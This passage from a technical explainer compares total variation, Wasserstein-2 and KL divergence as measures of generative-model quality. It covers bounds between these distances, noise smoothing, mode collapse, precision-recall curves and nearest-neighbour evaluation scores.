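| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 55 |
| 256 × 256, colour | 196,608 | 0.97 | 4.4 | 443 |
| 1,024 × 1,024, colour | 3,145,728 | over 0.99999 | 17.7 | 1,774 |

When an image's values are independent, its squared W2 is the sum of the squared W2s of the values. The average squared norm is also a sum over the values, so W2 stays at 1% of the typical norm at every image size. TV instead climbs towards its maximum of 1 as the image grows. It is at most the sum of the values' TVs, and Kontorovich proves that, until it nears 1, it is at least the square root of the sum of their squared TVs, up to a constant factor.

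The Gaussian shift is close to the slow end of that range, like the two nearly fair coins in the previous section. It takes 196,608 values, each with a TV of 0.004, to reach a TV of 0.97. If the errors were rare but conclusive, as when one coin occasionally lands heads and the other never does, 1,000 independent values with the same TV would be enough to reach 0.98.

The values in real photos aren't independent, and correlation can change TV enormously without affecting W2. For two Gaussians with the same covariance matrix Σ and means that differ by a vector v, Devroye and colleagues give a formula that amounts to

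TV = 2Φ(s/2) − 1, where s = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

The number s measures the shift v relative to how much the data vary in that direction, while W2 is the length of v, whatever Σ is.

Suppose every pair of values has correlation 0.5, for example because a shared overall brightness accounts for half of each value's variance. Adding 0.01 to every value makes the images slightly brighter, which is hard to detect because their brightness already varies so much. Adding 0.01 to half of the values and subtracting it from the other half is far easier to detect, because subtracting the total of one half from the total of the other cancels the shared brightness and leaves the shift.

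| Fault in the model | TV | W2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values, 0.01 added to each | 0.97 | 4.4 |
| Correlated values, 0.01 added to each | 0.006 | 4.4 |
| Correlated values, 0.01 added to half and subtracted from the other half | 0.998 | 4.4 |
| Independent values, no shift, but one image in 10,000 is blank | 0.0001 | 4.4 |

In the last row, one in 10,000 images is blank. A blank image has the value 0 everywhere and is about 443 away from a typical sample, so W2 is about 443 × √0.0001, or 4.4. W2 can therefore be the same for a model that gets every image slightly wrong as for one that gets almost every image right and a few completely wrong.

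## When does a bound in one distance give a bound in the other?

A small TV guarantees a small W2 if no output can lie very far from the others. A small W2 guarantees a small TV if the densities can't change much over short distances. Each counterexample in the previous section breaks one of these conditions. Even if neither condition holds, a bound on the W2 between two distributions gives a bound on the TV between them after the same random noise is added to both.

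### From TV to W2 on bounded data

Suppose all real and generated outputs lie in a region of diameter D, so that no two of them are more than D apart. Then

W2 ≤ D √TV.

The proof uses the best coupling for TV, which leaves the shared mass in place and pairs P's surplus with Q's. Under this coupling, x and y differ with probability TV and are never more than D apart, so their average squared distance is at most D² × TV. W2² is the smallest such average over all couplings, so it is also at most D² × TV.

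The Carnegie Mellon notes use the same coupling for every Wasserstein distance. For W1, the bound is D × TV, with no square root. The game theory paper *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses the W1 version to turn a TV bound on players' beliefs into a Wasserstein bound.

Images always meet the condition. If each of the 196,608 values of a 256 × 256 colour image lies between 0 and 1, the largest distance between two images is that between all black and all white, so D = √196,608 ≈ 443. A TV of 0.01 then allows a W2 of up to about 44, a tenth of the diameter. To guarantee a W2 of at most 1, we would need a TV of at most about 0.000005.

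The bound is exact if all the real images are black, and 1% of the model's images are white and the rest are black. Ordinary images are closer together than a black image and a white one. Two images of independent, uniformly random values are typically about 181 apart, and if all the misplaced mass had to travel that far, W2 would be 18 instead of 44. The bound is far looser when TV is large. In the previous section's Gaussian example, a faint brightness error gave a TV of 0.97 and a W2 of 4.4, but the bound for that TV is 437.

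Text also meets the condition if we limit the length of a passage and measure distance by counting the positions where two passages have different tokens. For passages of 1,000 tokens, the maximum distance D is 1,000, so a TV of 0.01 allows a W2 of up to 100 tokens. Many scientific quantities, such as energies, waiting times and financial losses, have no fixed upper limit, so they do not meet the condition.

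### From TV to W2 on unbounded data

Without a diameter, we can weight each bit of misplaced mass by its squared distance from the origin:

W2² ≤ 2 ∫ ‖x‖² |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

The same coupling proves this bound. When x and y differ, ‖x − y‖² is at most 2‖x‖² + 2‖y‖², and averaging this over the two surpluses gives the integral. *Rate estimates for weighted total variation norm in terms of Wasserstein distances* (Ivkovic and Rásonyi, 2025) cites the general version as Theorem 6.15 of Cédric Villani's textbook on optimal transport.

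The integral is a weighted TV, so a small ordinary TV isn't enough to make it small. We also need a limit on the tails. If the average of ‖x‖⁴ is at most M under both P and Q, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

W2 ≤ 2 (M × TV)^(1/4).

For a single measurement scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with M = 3 as for a normal distribution, a TV of 0.01 guarantees only that W2 is at most 0.83 standard deviations. Reducing this bound to 0.083 requires a TV of 0.000001.

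The guarantee is weaker when fewer moments are finite. If moments are finite only up to some order m > 2, W2 is at most a constant times TV to the power 1/2 − 1/m. Economists often estimate that the probability of a stock return larger than x falls roughly as 1/x³ for large x. Moments of order 3 and above would then be infinite, so the power would be below 1/6.

Both the model and the data must satisfy the limit on the tails. A developer can enforce it on the model by clipping its outputs to a fixed range, but this is harmless only if the real data almost never leave that range.

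### From KL to W2

KL already bounds TV through Pinsker's inequality. On bounded data, we can therefore chain the two bounds:

W2 ≤ D √TV ≤ D (KL/2)^(1/4).

For some distributions, a much better bound is available. Michel Talagrand proved in 1996 that if the model distribution Q is a standard Gaussian, then every P satisfies

W2(P, Q)² ≤ 2 KL(P ‖ Q).

Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, present the short proof for distributions on a line. Let T be the increasing map that carries Q to P. It matches quantiles, so it is the optimal plan, and W2² is the average of (T(x) − x)² over Q. Since T carries q to p, we have p(T(x)) T′(x) = q(x), where T′ is the slope of T. The log-ratio of the densities at the point T(x) is therefore

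½ (T(x)² − x²) − log T′(x) = ½ (T(x) − x)² + x (T(x) − x) − log T′(x).

For a Gaussian, integration by parts shows that x (T(x) − x) has the same average as T′(x) − 1. Taking averages over Q gives

KL(P ‖ Q) = ½ W2² + E[ T′(x) − 1 − log T′(x) ].

The last term is never negative, because t − 1 is at least log t for every positive t. It measures how much T stretches or squeezes the line. It is zero when T is a pure shift, so Talagrand's inequality then holds with equality.

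The constant 2 is the same in every dimension, which makes the inequality useful when the KL is large. Suppose a model of 256 × 256 colour images falls short of the best possible likelihood by 0.01 bits per dimension, the unit developers often use to report likelihoods. Its KL is then about 1,363 nats, and both Pinsker's inequality and the chained bound are uninformative. But if the model were a standard Gaussian, W2 would be at most 52, compared with a typical image norm of 443.

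Few generative models are close to Gaussian. *Weighted CKP Inequalities Involving Rényi Divergence Powers* (Bobkov and Duggal, 2025) notes that a bound of the same form, W2² ≤ C × KL, holds for some constant C if Q has a log-concave density relative to a Gaussian. This condition excludes distributions with well-separated modes. Gozlan and Léonard show that any Q with such a bound has tails about as light as a Gaussian's, which excludes heavy-tailed data.

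Separate clusters can rule out a constant C even if the tails are light. Suppose half of Q's images are cats and half are dogs, with a gap of at least r between the clusters. P is the same except that a share ½ + ε of its images are cats. KL is about 2ε², but a share ε of the mass has to cross the gap, so W2² is at least r²ε. As ε shrinks, W2² becomes arbitrarily large relative to KL, so no constant C works. With r = 10 and ε = 0.01, W2 is at least 1, whereas Talagrand's inequality would limit it to 0.02. If a little mass fills the gap, a constant may exist, but it can be very large.

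François Bolley and Cédric Villani proved weaker bounds that allow for clusters. If the average of exp(c‖x‖⁴) under Q is finite for some c > 0, W2 is at most a constant times KL^(1/4). If only the average of exp(c‖x‖²) is finite, the bound has an extra term proportional to KL^(1/2). The cats and dogs example shows that the fourth root is unavoidable, because its W2 is r√ε, which is approximately r (KL/2)^(1/4).

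Bobkov and Duggal get by with ordinary moments by replacing KL with a stricter divergence. One choice is the chi-squared divergence χ², the average of (p/q − 1)² over Q. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the weighted TV bound gives

W2 ≤ √2 × (E‖x‖⁴)^(1/4) × (χ²)^(1/4),

where the average is over Q alone. We don't need a separate condition on P, because a finite χ² already limits how much mass P can have where Q has little.

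In most cases, therefore, the fourth-root bound is the only one available for images and text. Images probably form clusters. Text is discrete, so the argument about cats and dogs applies to any two passages. A bound like Talagrand's is most likely to hold for physical systems that fluctuate around a single stable state.

### From W2 to TV on a finite set

Suppose there are only finitely many possible outputs, and the smallest distance between two different ones is d_min. Then

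TV ≤ (W2 / d_min)².

To prove that W2² ≥ d_min² · TV, take the best coupling of x and y for W2. Whenever x and y differ, their squared distance is at least d_min², so W2² is at least d_min² times the probability that they differ, and that probability is at least TV.

Together with the bound for bounded data, this means that on any one finite set, TV and W2 go to zero together. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (Ding, Daskalakis and Feizi, 2021) uses such a link for data with a known structure, such as a chain in which each variable depends only on the one before. The aim is to bound the distance between the full distributions by comparing only small groups of neighbouring variables. TV allows this because the full TV is at most twice the sum of the groups' TVs. Wasserstein distances do not allow it in general, but the paper proves a similar bound on a finite set, with an extra factor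 of √2 × D/d_min for W2.

This factor can be very large for digital images, which usually store each value as one of 256 levels and so form a finite set. On a scale from 0 to 1, d_min is 1/255 and D/d_min is about 113,000. The TV bound is informative only if W2 is below 1/255, which is less than a thousandth of the W2 produced by a uniform brightness error of 0.01.

The bound is somewhat more useful for text, where d_min is 1 if we measure distance by the number of differing tokens. The same argument without the squares gives TV ≤ W1, where W1 is the average number of tokens that differ between paired passages under the best coupling. If that average is 0.02, TV is at most 0.02. But if every pair of 1,000-token passages differs in one token, the bound is 1, which is trivial. If we instead measure the distance between vectors that a network computes from the passages, d_min may be tiny, because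 two different passages can have nearly the same vector.

### From W2 to TV for smooth densities

For continuous data, smoothness can replace the smallest gap. Suppose both densities have derivatives up to order s, and the integral of each derivative's absolute value is finite. Then

TV ≤ C × W1^(s/(s+1)),

where C depends on the size of those integrals. W1 is never larger than W2, so the bound also holds with W2 in its place. Minwoo Chae and Stephen Walker established a bound of this kind in 2020. Acciaio, Hou and Pammer (2025), in *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones*, extend it to weighted versions of TV.

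Their proof blurs both densities by averaging each over a window of width h. Blurring a smooth density changes it by at most a constant times h^s. Once blurred, the two densities differ by at most a constant times W1/h, because moving mass a short distance has little effect on an average over a wide window. TV is therefore at most a constant times

h^s + W1/h.

Narrowing the window shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. The best width h has h^(s+1) proportional to W1, which makes both terms proportional to W1^(s/(s+1)).

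The narrow bands from the previous section show why this exponent is natural. Reduce the height of the waves from 1 to n^(−s), so that the density on the interval from 0 to 1 is

1 + n^(−s) sin(2πnx).

Each derivative multiplies the wave by 2πn, so the derivative of order s has a height of (2π)^s for every n. The whole sequence is equally smooth in this sense. TV is n^(−s)/π. On a line, as Panaretos and Zemel note, W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which here is n^(−(s+1))/(2π). Eliminating n gives

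TV = (1/π) × (2π W1)^(s/(s+1)).

So no larger exponent is possible for densities of smoothness s. The table shows how large TV can be in this example when W1 is about 10⁻⁶.

| Smoothness s | Number of waves n | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 159,000 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 399 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 54 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.00002 |

If the densities have derivatives of every order and their tails decay fast enough, the exponent on W2 can be as close to 1 as we like. Ivkovic and Rásonyi prove this for a weighted TV that also controls the averages of some unbounded quantities. Under stricter conditions, they bound the weighted TV by a constant times W2 × |log W2|^(2d+1), where d is the dimension. The power of the logarithm is 3 in one dimension but 393,217 for an image with 196,608 pixel values, where the bound is useless unless W2 is extremely small.

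The constant C can also grow with dimension. Acciaio and colleagues add up the integrals for all the partial derivatives. For standard Gaussian noise with 196,608 values, the first derivatives alone contribute about 157,000 to this sum.

Under the manifold hypothesis, images have no density in pixel space, so this bound doesn't apply to them. It doesn't apply to text either, because text is discrete. It suits low-dimensional scientific measurements best, because random instrument error tends to smooth their densities. But the model's density must be equally smooth, and a model that gets the averages right could still have fine ripples in its density.

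### Adding noise to both distributions

We can create the smoothness ourselves. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the real and generated samples, and call the resulting distributions P_σ and Q_σ. Then, for any P and Q,

TV(P_σ, Q_σ) ≤ W1(P, Q) / (σ√(2π))

KL(P_σ ‖ Q_σ) ≤ W2(P, Q)² / (2σ²).

The proof starts with the case where P always produces x and Q always produces y. The noised distributions are then two Gaussians whose centres are ‖x − y‖ apart. Their TV is 2Φ(‖x − y‖/(2σ)) − 1, which is at most ‖x − y‖/(σ√(2π)) because the slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π). Their KL is ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²).

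For general P and Q, we draw x and y from a coupling and then add the noise. P_σ and Q_σ are then mixtures of Gaussians centred at the x values and the y values respectively. TV and KL are both jointly convex, so the TV or KL between the two mixtures is at most its average over the paired components.

For TV, this follows from coupling the two noisy samples for each pair so that they are equal as often as possible. The probability that they differ is then the average of the TVs for the pairs. For KL, suppose each noisy sample comes with a record of the pair (x, y) that produced it. The record has the same distribution in both cases, so the KL between the joint distributions of sample and record is the average of the KLs for the pairs. By the data processing inequality, discarding the record can't increase the KL.

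Both inequalities now follow if we choose the optimal coupling for W1 in the first case and for W2 in the second. Altschuler and Chewi (2023), in *Shifted Composition I*, call this argument the convexity principle.

If we add Gaussian noise to samples from both P and Q, a bound in Wasserstein-2 gives a bound in TV between the noisy samples, with no condition on P or Q. In an earlier example, the real temperature was always 0 degrees and the model's was always 0.001, so TV was 1. If we read both with a thermometer whose error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the TV between the readings is at most 0.004.

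For images, the noise has to be very strong. Suppose the data consist of a single 256 × 256 colour image and the model always produces that image with 0.01 added to every value. Both W1 and W2 are then 4.4.

| Noise σ | TV bound | Actual TV | KL bound (also the actual KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 (uninformative) | 0.97 | 9.8 |
| 4.4 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The bounds are nearly exact here, but it takes noise with a standard deviation σ of 18 times the full brightness range to bring TV down to 0.1. In general, σ must be about four times W1 to guarantee a TV of 0.1. Weaker noise can be enough if the errors cancel locally. For the narrow bands with n = 100, noise of σ = 0.01 reduces TV from 0.318 to about 0.0016, well below the bound of 0.063.

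The same noise can't increase W2, because we can add identical noise to x and y and leave the gap between them unchanged. Chen and Niles-Weed (2020), in *Asymptotics of Smoothed Wasserstein Distances*, work out what happens to it as σ grows. They assume that both distributions have light tails. If the means differ, W2 tends to the distance between them. If the first n moments agree but the next ones don't, W2² shrinks in proportion to σ^(−2n), and KL in proportion to σ^(−2n−2). For large σ,

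W2² ≈ (2σ²/(n + 1)) × KL,

with both distances taken after the noise. Heavy noise therefore makes the distances nearly interchangeable, even though they may have been very different beforehand.

For example, let P be a fair coin with values −1 and 1, and let Q be the standard normal distribution. Their TV is 1, their W2 is 0.64, and their first three moments agree. If we add Gaussian noise with σ = 10 to both, the convexity argument gives a KL of at most 0.002, but the limit formula gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

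These bounds compare only the noised distributions. A W2 bound between the noised distributions also gives one between the originals, because the noise moves each sample by about σ√d. This does not work for TV. Whether this limitation matters depends on the application. If a detector adds Gaussian noise to every measurement and a simulation adds the same noise as its final step, scientists want to compare the noised distributions. For photographs, a slight error can be obvious in a clean picture and undetectable in a very noisy one. For text, Gaussian noise only makes sense after converting the tokens to vectors.

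### Noise that builds up over time

Altschuler and Chewi extend the KL bound to processes that add noise gradually. In a Langevin diffusion, a point slides downhill on an energy surface V while constant random kicks push it around. Start one copy from P and another from Q, run both for a time t, and call the resulting distributions P_t and Q_t. If the curvature of V is at least α in every direction, then

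KL(P_t ‖ Q_t) ≤ α / (2(e^(2αt) − 1)) × W2(P, Q)².

A reverse transport inequality bounds KL by W2, rather than W2 by KL as a transport inequality does. Some proofs about samplers use it to convert a W2 error into a KL or TV error.

If V is constant, the diffusion adds Gaussian noise with variance 2t. As α tends to 0, the formula tends to W2²/(4t), which is the earlier bound with σ² = 2t.

Suppose we split the time into N short steps of length h, each of which adds Gaussian noise with variance 2h. Applying the earlier bound only to the last step gives a bound proportional to 1/h, which becomes useless as the steps get shorter. Altschuler and Chewi instead add a third copy that starts where the second one does. At each step they shift it slightly towards the first copy, so that the two meet exactly at the end. The noise in each step partly hides the shift, and the KL bound is the sum of the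 small contributions from these shifts.

Suppose V is flat and the first two copies start a distance r apart. Each push has length r/N and adds (r/N)²/(4h) to the bound on the KL divergence. The N pushes add up to r²/(4Nh) = r²/(4t), which doesn't depend on the step size h when t is fixed. The convexity principle then extends the result from single starting points to distributions.

If α is positive, the two copies also move closer together, and the bound shrinks exponentially. For V = ‖x‖²/2, where α = 1, the bound is exact when P and Q are single points. With this V, a W2 of 4.4 guarantees a KL of at most 0.02, and so a TV of at most 0.1, after a time of about 3.1. By then the process has multiplied the original image by about 0.045 and added noise with a standard deviation close to 1.

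The formula also covers negative α, so the energy surface can have several valleys, like that of a molecule with several stable shapes. The bound then stays at or above |α| W2²/2 however long the process runs. Two copies that start in different valleys can stay apart for a very long time if the noise is too weak to carry them across.

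## What does each distance say about sample quality and missing modes?

A generative model can produce unrealistic samples or fail to produce some kinds of real data. A small TV or W2 limits both faults. A large value of either shows that something is wrong, but not which fault is causing it.

### Four faulty models

Suppose the data form 100 equally common modes in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Each mode is a ball of radius 0.1 with the data spread evenly inside it, and the nearest other mode is at distance r. The four models below learn this distribution imperfectly.

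- Model A never produces 5 of the modes. Instead, it produces a neighbour of each one twice as often as it should.
- Model B produces all 100 modes, but 5% of its samples are junk. Each junk sample lies at distance r from the mode it should have belonged to, and at least that far from every other mode.
- Model C produces all 100 modes in the right proportions but blurs them slightly, so its balls are 5% wider than the real ones.
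- Model D produces all 100 modes perfectly but in slightly wrong proportions. In each pair of neighbouring modes, one appears 10% too often and the other 10% too rarely.

Models A, B and D each have 5% of their mass in the wrong place, and that mass has to travel a distance r. All three therefore have a TV of 0.05 and a W2 of about r√0.05.

Model C's balls are slightly wider than the real ones. The volume of a ball in 10,000 dimensions grows with the 10,000th power of its radius, so a real ball takes up only about 10⁻²¹² of the wider one's volume. Nearly all of Model C's samples therefore land just outside the real balls, and TV is practically 1. But pulling each sample inwards by only about 0.005 would repair the model.

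| Model | Fault | TV | W2 if r = 10 | W2 if r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drops 5 modes | 0.05 | 2.2 | 224 |
| B | 5% junk | 0.05 | 2.2 | 224 |
| C | Slight blur | almost 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| D | Wrong proportions | 0.05 | 2.2 | 224 |

Model C is almost the worst model possible by TV but by far the best by W2. Someone who looked at samples one at a time would find fault only with Model B, because one in twenty of its samples is junk.

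W2 doesn't determine the number of missing modes either. A model that drops 20 modes whose neighbours are at distance 5 has a W2 of √(0.2 × 25) ≈ 2.2, the same as Model A with r = 10.

### What a small value rules out

If a model drops modes that make up a share w of the data, a sample has probability w of coming from those modes under P and probability 0 under Q, so TV is at least w. By the same argument, TV is at least the share of the model's samples that are junk. A TV below 0.01 therefore guarantees that the model at least occasionally produces every mode that makes up 1% or more of the data, and that less than 1% of its samples are junk. Rarer modes can still be missing, since a model with a TV of 0.01 could drop ten modes that each make up 0.1% of the data.

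How small W2 must be to rule out a dropped mode depends on how isolated the mode is. If a model drops a mode containing a share w of the data, and everything it generates is at least a distance r from that mode, then W2 is at least r√w. With 100 equally weighted modes and r = 10, a W2 below 1 rules out dropping any of them. With r = 0.5, W2 would have to be below 0.05 to rule this out.

W2 limits how many junk samples a model can produce. By the earlier argument about margins, at most a fraction W2²/t² of the model's samples can lie farther than t from all real data. If W2 is 1, at most 1% of samples can be more than 10 away, but every sample could be 1 away.

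### Why neither distance separates the two faults

TV and W2 are both symmetric, so they don't change if we swap P and Q. Suppose we treat Model B's output as the data and the original data as the model. The junk is now a mode that makes up 5% of the data, and the model never produces it. TV and W2 are the same as before, so we can't tell junk samples from a dropped mode using only these two numbers.

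KL isn't symmetric, and it does separate the two models. KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite for Model A and only log(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05 for Model B, while KL(Q ‖ P) is about 0.07 for Model A and infinite for Model B. Maximum-likelihood training minimises KL(P ‖ Q), so it penalises a dropped mode without limit but junk only mildly. An infinite value isn't a very useful score, though, because it is the same whether the model drops one rare mode or half the data.

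The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual score for image generators, is symmetric too. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018), Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used photos from five classes as the data and photos from the first k classes as the "model", with k ranging from one to ten. The four-class model, which is missing one class, had about the same FID as the six-class model, which has one too many. They also trained two generative networks on handwritten digits, and both networks had an FID of 49. One produced good digits but only some of the ten, and the other produced all ten badly.

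### The precision-recall curve

Sajjadi and colleagues replace the single number with two. Precision measures how much of the model's output is realistic, and recall measures how much of the data the model can produce. To define them, they look for a distribution μ that P and Q have in common:

P = β μ + (1 − β) ν_P

Q = α μ + (1 − α) ν_Q

Here, ν_P is the part of the data that the model misses, and ν_Q is the part of the model's output that doesn't belong to the data. If such a decomposition exists, the model has precision α at recall β.

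Different choices of μ give different pairs, which together form a curve. For each positive number λ, the best pair is

α(λ) = Σ min(λ P(x), Q(x)), β(λ) = α(λ)/λ

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. A large λ gives the end of the curve with high precision, and a small λ gives the end with high recall.

At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal the overlap between P and Q, which is 1 − TV. So TV fixes one point on the curve, the one where precision equals recall. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, write the whole curve in the same terms:

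α(λ) = (λ + 1)/2 − ½ Σ |λ P(x) − Q(x)|.

For Model A, 90 modes have the right share, 5 have double their share and 5 have none, so α(λ) = 0.9 min(λ, 1) + 0.05 min(λ, 2). For Model B, α(λ) = min(λ, 0.95).

| Model | Precision = recall = 1 − TV | Highest recall | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (drops 5 modes) | 0.95 | 0.95, at precision 0.95 | 1, at recall 0.5 |
| B (5% junk) | 0.95 | 1, at precision 0.95 | 0.95, at recall 1 |
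| C (slight blur) | almost 0 | 1, at precision almost 0 | almost 0, at recall 1 |

The curves for Models A and B share the point that TV determines and differ elsewhere. Model A reaches precision 1 only at recall 0.5. Precision 1 requires μ to equal Q, and Q gives the doubled modes 2% each while the data give them only 1%, so Q can make up at most half of the data distribution. Swapping P and Q swaps precision and recall, so the curves, unlike TV, distinguish junk samples from dropped modes.

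Model C's precision is almost 0 because this curve, like TV, doesn't measure how far a sample is from the data. For image data, Sajjadi and colleagues convert each image to a feature vector with a pretrained network, sort the real and generated vectors together into 20 clusters, and compare the number of each kind in every cluster. A slightly blurred photo would probably land in the right cluster and count as realistic. But the curve then doesn't show any fault that leaves samples in the right clusters.

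### Judging several samples at once

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to fool a discriminator, a second network trained to tell generated samples from real ones. GANs are known for dropping modes, and Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, argue that this is partly because the discriminator classifies one sample at a time. A perfect discriminator's accuracy on single samples depends only on TV, so training against it does not favor Model D, which only gets proportions wrong, over Model A, which drops modes.

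They propose "packing", in which the discriminator judges m samples together, either all real or all generated. As m increases, the TV between real and generated batches grows at very different rates for different models, as it did for the two pairs of coins earlier. Models A and B behave like the first pair, with a batch TV of 1 − 0.95^m, and Model D behaves like the second pair.

| Samples judged together | A (drops 5 modes) | B (5% junk) | D (wrong proportions) |
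|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.38 |

Lin and colleagues generalize this by saying that a model has (ε, δ)-mode collapse if some set of outputs has probability at least δ under the data and at most ε under the model, so Model A has (0, 0.05)-mode collapse. They prove that among all models with the same single-sample TV, those with severe collapse have a batch TV near the top of the possible range. But comparing batches doesn't separate Model A from Model B, because junk increases the batch TV just as quickly.

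Packing also doesn't help distinguish these models by W2. Squared W2 adds up over independent samples, so the W2 between batches of m samples is √m times the W2 for one sample, regardless of what is wrong with the model.

In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues stacked three handwritten digits into each image, giving 1,000 possible combinations. A standard GAN produced 79 of them on average. With a discriminator that judged pairs of images, the same GAN produced all 1,000 in each of ten runs. The gain was smaller with weaker discriminators. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, pairs raised the count from 79 to 485, and groups of four raised it to 667.

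Packing samples in pairs even helped a GAN trained with a loss based on W1, increasing the number of combinations it produced from 314 to 928. The theorems are about TV, so they don't explain this gain.

### Generators that can't jump between modes

Some generators drop modes or produce junk for a more basic reason. A GAN turns Gaussian noise into a sample in a single pass through a network. If the network is L-Lipschitz, its output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the noise. Developers often keep L small to make training more stable.

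Suppose the data have two equally common modes a distance r apart. The noise values that lead to one mode must then be at least r/L away from those that lead to the other. Gaussian noise has no gap in it, so some of the noise always falls in between and produces samples that belong to neither mode. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022), turn this argument into a lower bound:

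TV ≥ Φ(r/(2L)) − ½.

As r grows, the bound tends to ½, the TV of a model that drops one of the two modes.

The bound isn't tight. If each mode is a single point, the lowest possible TV is Φ(r/L) − ½. The generator that achieves it sends half of the noise to one mode, then moves towards the other as steeply as L allows. All of the error comes from the second mode appearing too rarely. A TV of 0.05 requires L to be at least about 8r. *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives a similar result for more general data, where the steepness needed for a given TV also grows in proportion to the distance between modes.

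TV depends only on r/L, the ratio of the distance between the modes to the generator's maximum slope, but W2 also depends on r itself. For example, if a generator sends noise well below zero to one mode and noise well above zero to the other, and crosses between them at slope L, its W2 is about 0.18 r√(r/L) when r/L is small.

| r/L | Lowest possible TV | W2 of the generator above, r = 10 | W2 of the generator above, r = 1,000 |
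|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 58 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.8 | 181 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 4.2 | 425 |

The two distances also rank generators differently when L is far too small to reach both modes. A generator that drops one mode and produces the other perfectly has a TV of 0.5 and a W2 of 0.71r. One that always produces the point halfway between the modes has a higher TV, 1, but a lower W2, 0.5r. If the modes are two photographs and the ground metric compares pixels, the halfway point is an average of the two images, like a double exposure.

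Salmona and colleagues saw both compromises when they trained small models on a mixture of two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres 20 apart. To match this mixture exactly, a network would need an L of at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A variational autoencoder, another generator that works in a single pass, filled the gap between the curves with junk. A GAN left the gap mostly empty but lost parts of the data. (Neither model trains on TV or W2 directly, so the distances don't by themselves explain the difference.)

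A diffusion model reproduced both curves without filling the gap. Salmona and colleagues suggest this is because it applies its network many times, so the whole process can be far steeper than the network. But on noisy copies of two digit images, it got the shape of each mode right and the proportions wrong, like Model D.

### Nearest-neighbour scores

Most papers estimate only the two ends of the precision-recall curve, precision and recall, using distances between feature vectors. The method draws a ball around each real sample, reaching to its k-th nearest real neighbour, and does the same for the generated samples. Four common scores are based on these balls.

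- Precision is the share of generated samples that fall in at least one real ball.
- Recall is the share of real samples that fall in at least one generated ball.
- Density is the average number of real balls that contain a generated sample, divided by k.
- Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated sample.

A sample now counts as realistic if it is close enough to real data, but in high dimensions this often doesn't help Model C. Two random points in a ball of radius 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions are almost always about 0.141 apart, while Model C's samples are about 0.145 from the real ones. With a few thousand samples per mode, no generated sample falls in the ball around a real sample, so precision is 0, and every real sample falls in the ball around a generated one, so recall is 1. If Model C's modes were 5% narrower than the real ones instead of 5% wider, precision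 would be 1 and recall 0, although the error would be just as small.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran a similar test with real and generated data on the surfaces of spheres of different sizes, and only three of twelve metrics responded correctly. They tested the twelve metrics, six for realism and six for diversity, on simple artificial data where the right answer was known, and concluded that all were flawed. Out of 30 criteria, density met 18, coverage 13, precision 11 and recall 9.

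In two of Räisä and colleagues' tests, the model loses nine of ten modes, one at a time in the first test and all gradually together in the second. Recall fell as it should in the first test but not in the second. Coverage passed both but failed another test, in which the model first gained real modes and then added modes that are not in the data. None of the twelve metrics detected a large error in one dimension when many others were correct. Räisä and colleagues advise against using any of the metrics to decide whether a model is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another model.

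They also respond to the objection that toy data are unrealistic, arguing that a metric that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. That seems right for the basic failures, but some of the 30 criteria require exact values, which matter less when a researcher only wants to rank models.

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) modifies the Density and Coverage scores. Density can be high despite bad samples, because a sample that falls in many of the balls around real data points makes up for one that falls in none. Clipped Density caps each sample's contribution at 1 and shrinks unusually large balls to the median size. The paper also rescales both scores so that a dataset with a share x of bad samples scores 1 − x. On this scale, the best CIFAR-10 models scored only about 0.4, equivalent to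 a dataset with 60% bad samples.

In *GICDM* (2026), the same three researchers trace many of the remaining failures to "hubs", points that in high dimensions are among the nearest neighbours of a huge number of others, even points they have little in common with. After they corrected the distances for hubs, their density score met 23 of the 30 criteria and their coverage score met 22, up from 18 for each.

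The correction also reversed a suspicious result on real images. Guidance, a setting that makes a diffusion model's samples more typical of the requested class, should reduce variety. With guidance, the uncorrected coverage score rose from 0.64 to 0.83, while the corrected score fell from 0.79 to 0.55.

### Do the scores respond to more samples?

In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on a simulated perfect generator. They treated real photos from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, as a model's samples and compared them with other real photos.

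| Number of samples | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 4.13 |
| 30,000 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.37 |
| 50,000 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

They argue that recall should have risen, because a larger set of real photos covers the data more densely. This conflicts with Räisä and colleagues' criterion that a metric should stabilize once there are enough samples. The generator is the same in every row, so its score arguably shouldn't change. The more serious problem is that a perfect generator scores about 0.5 when the ideal value is 1.

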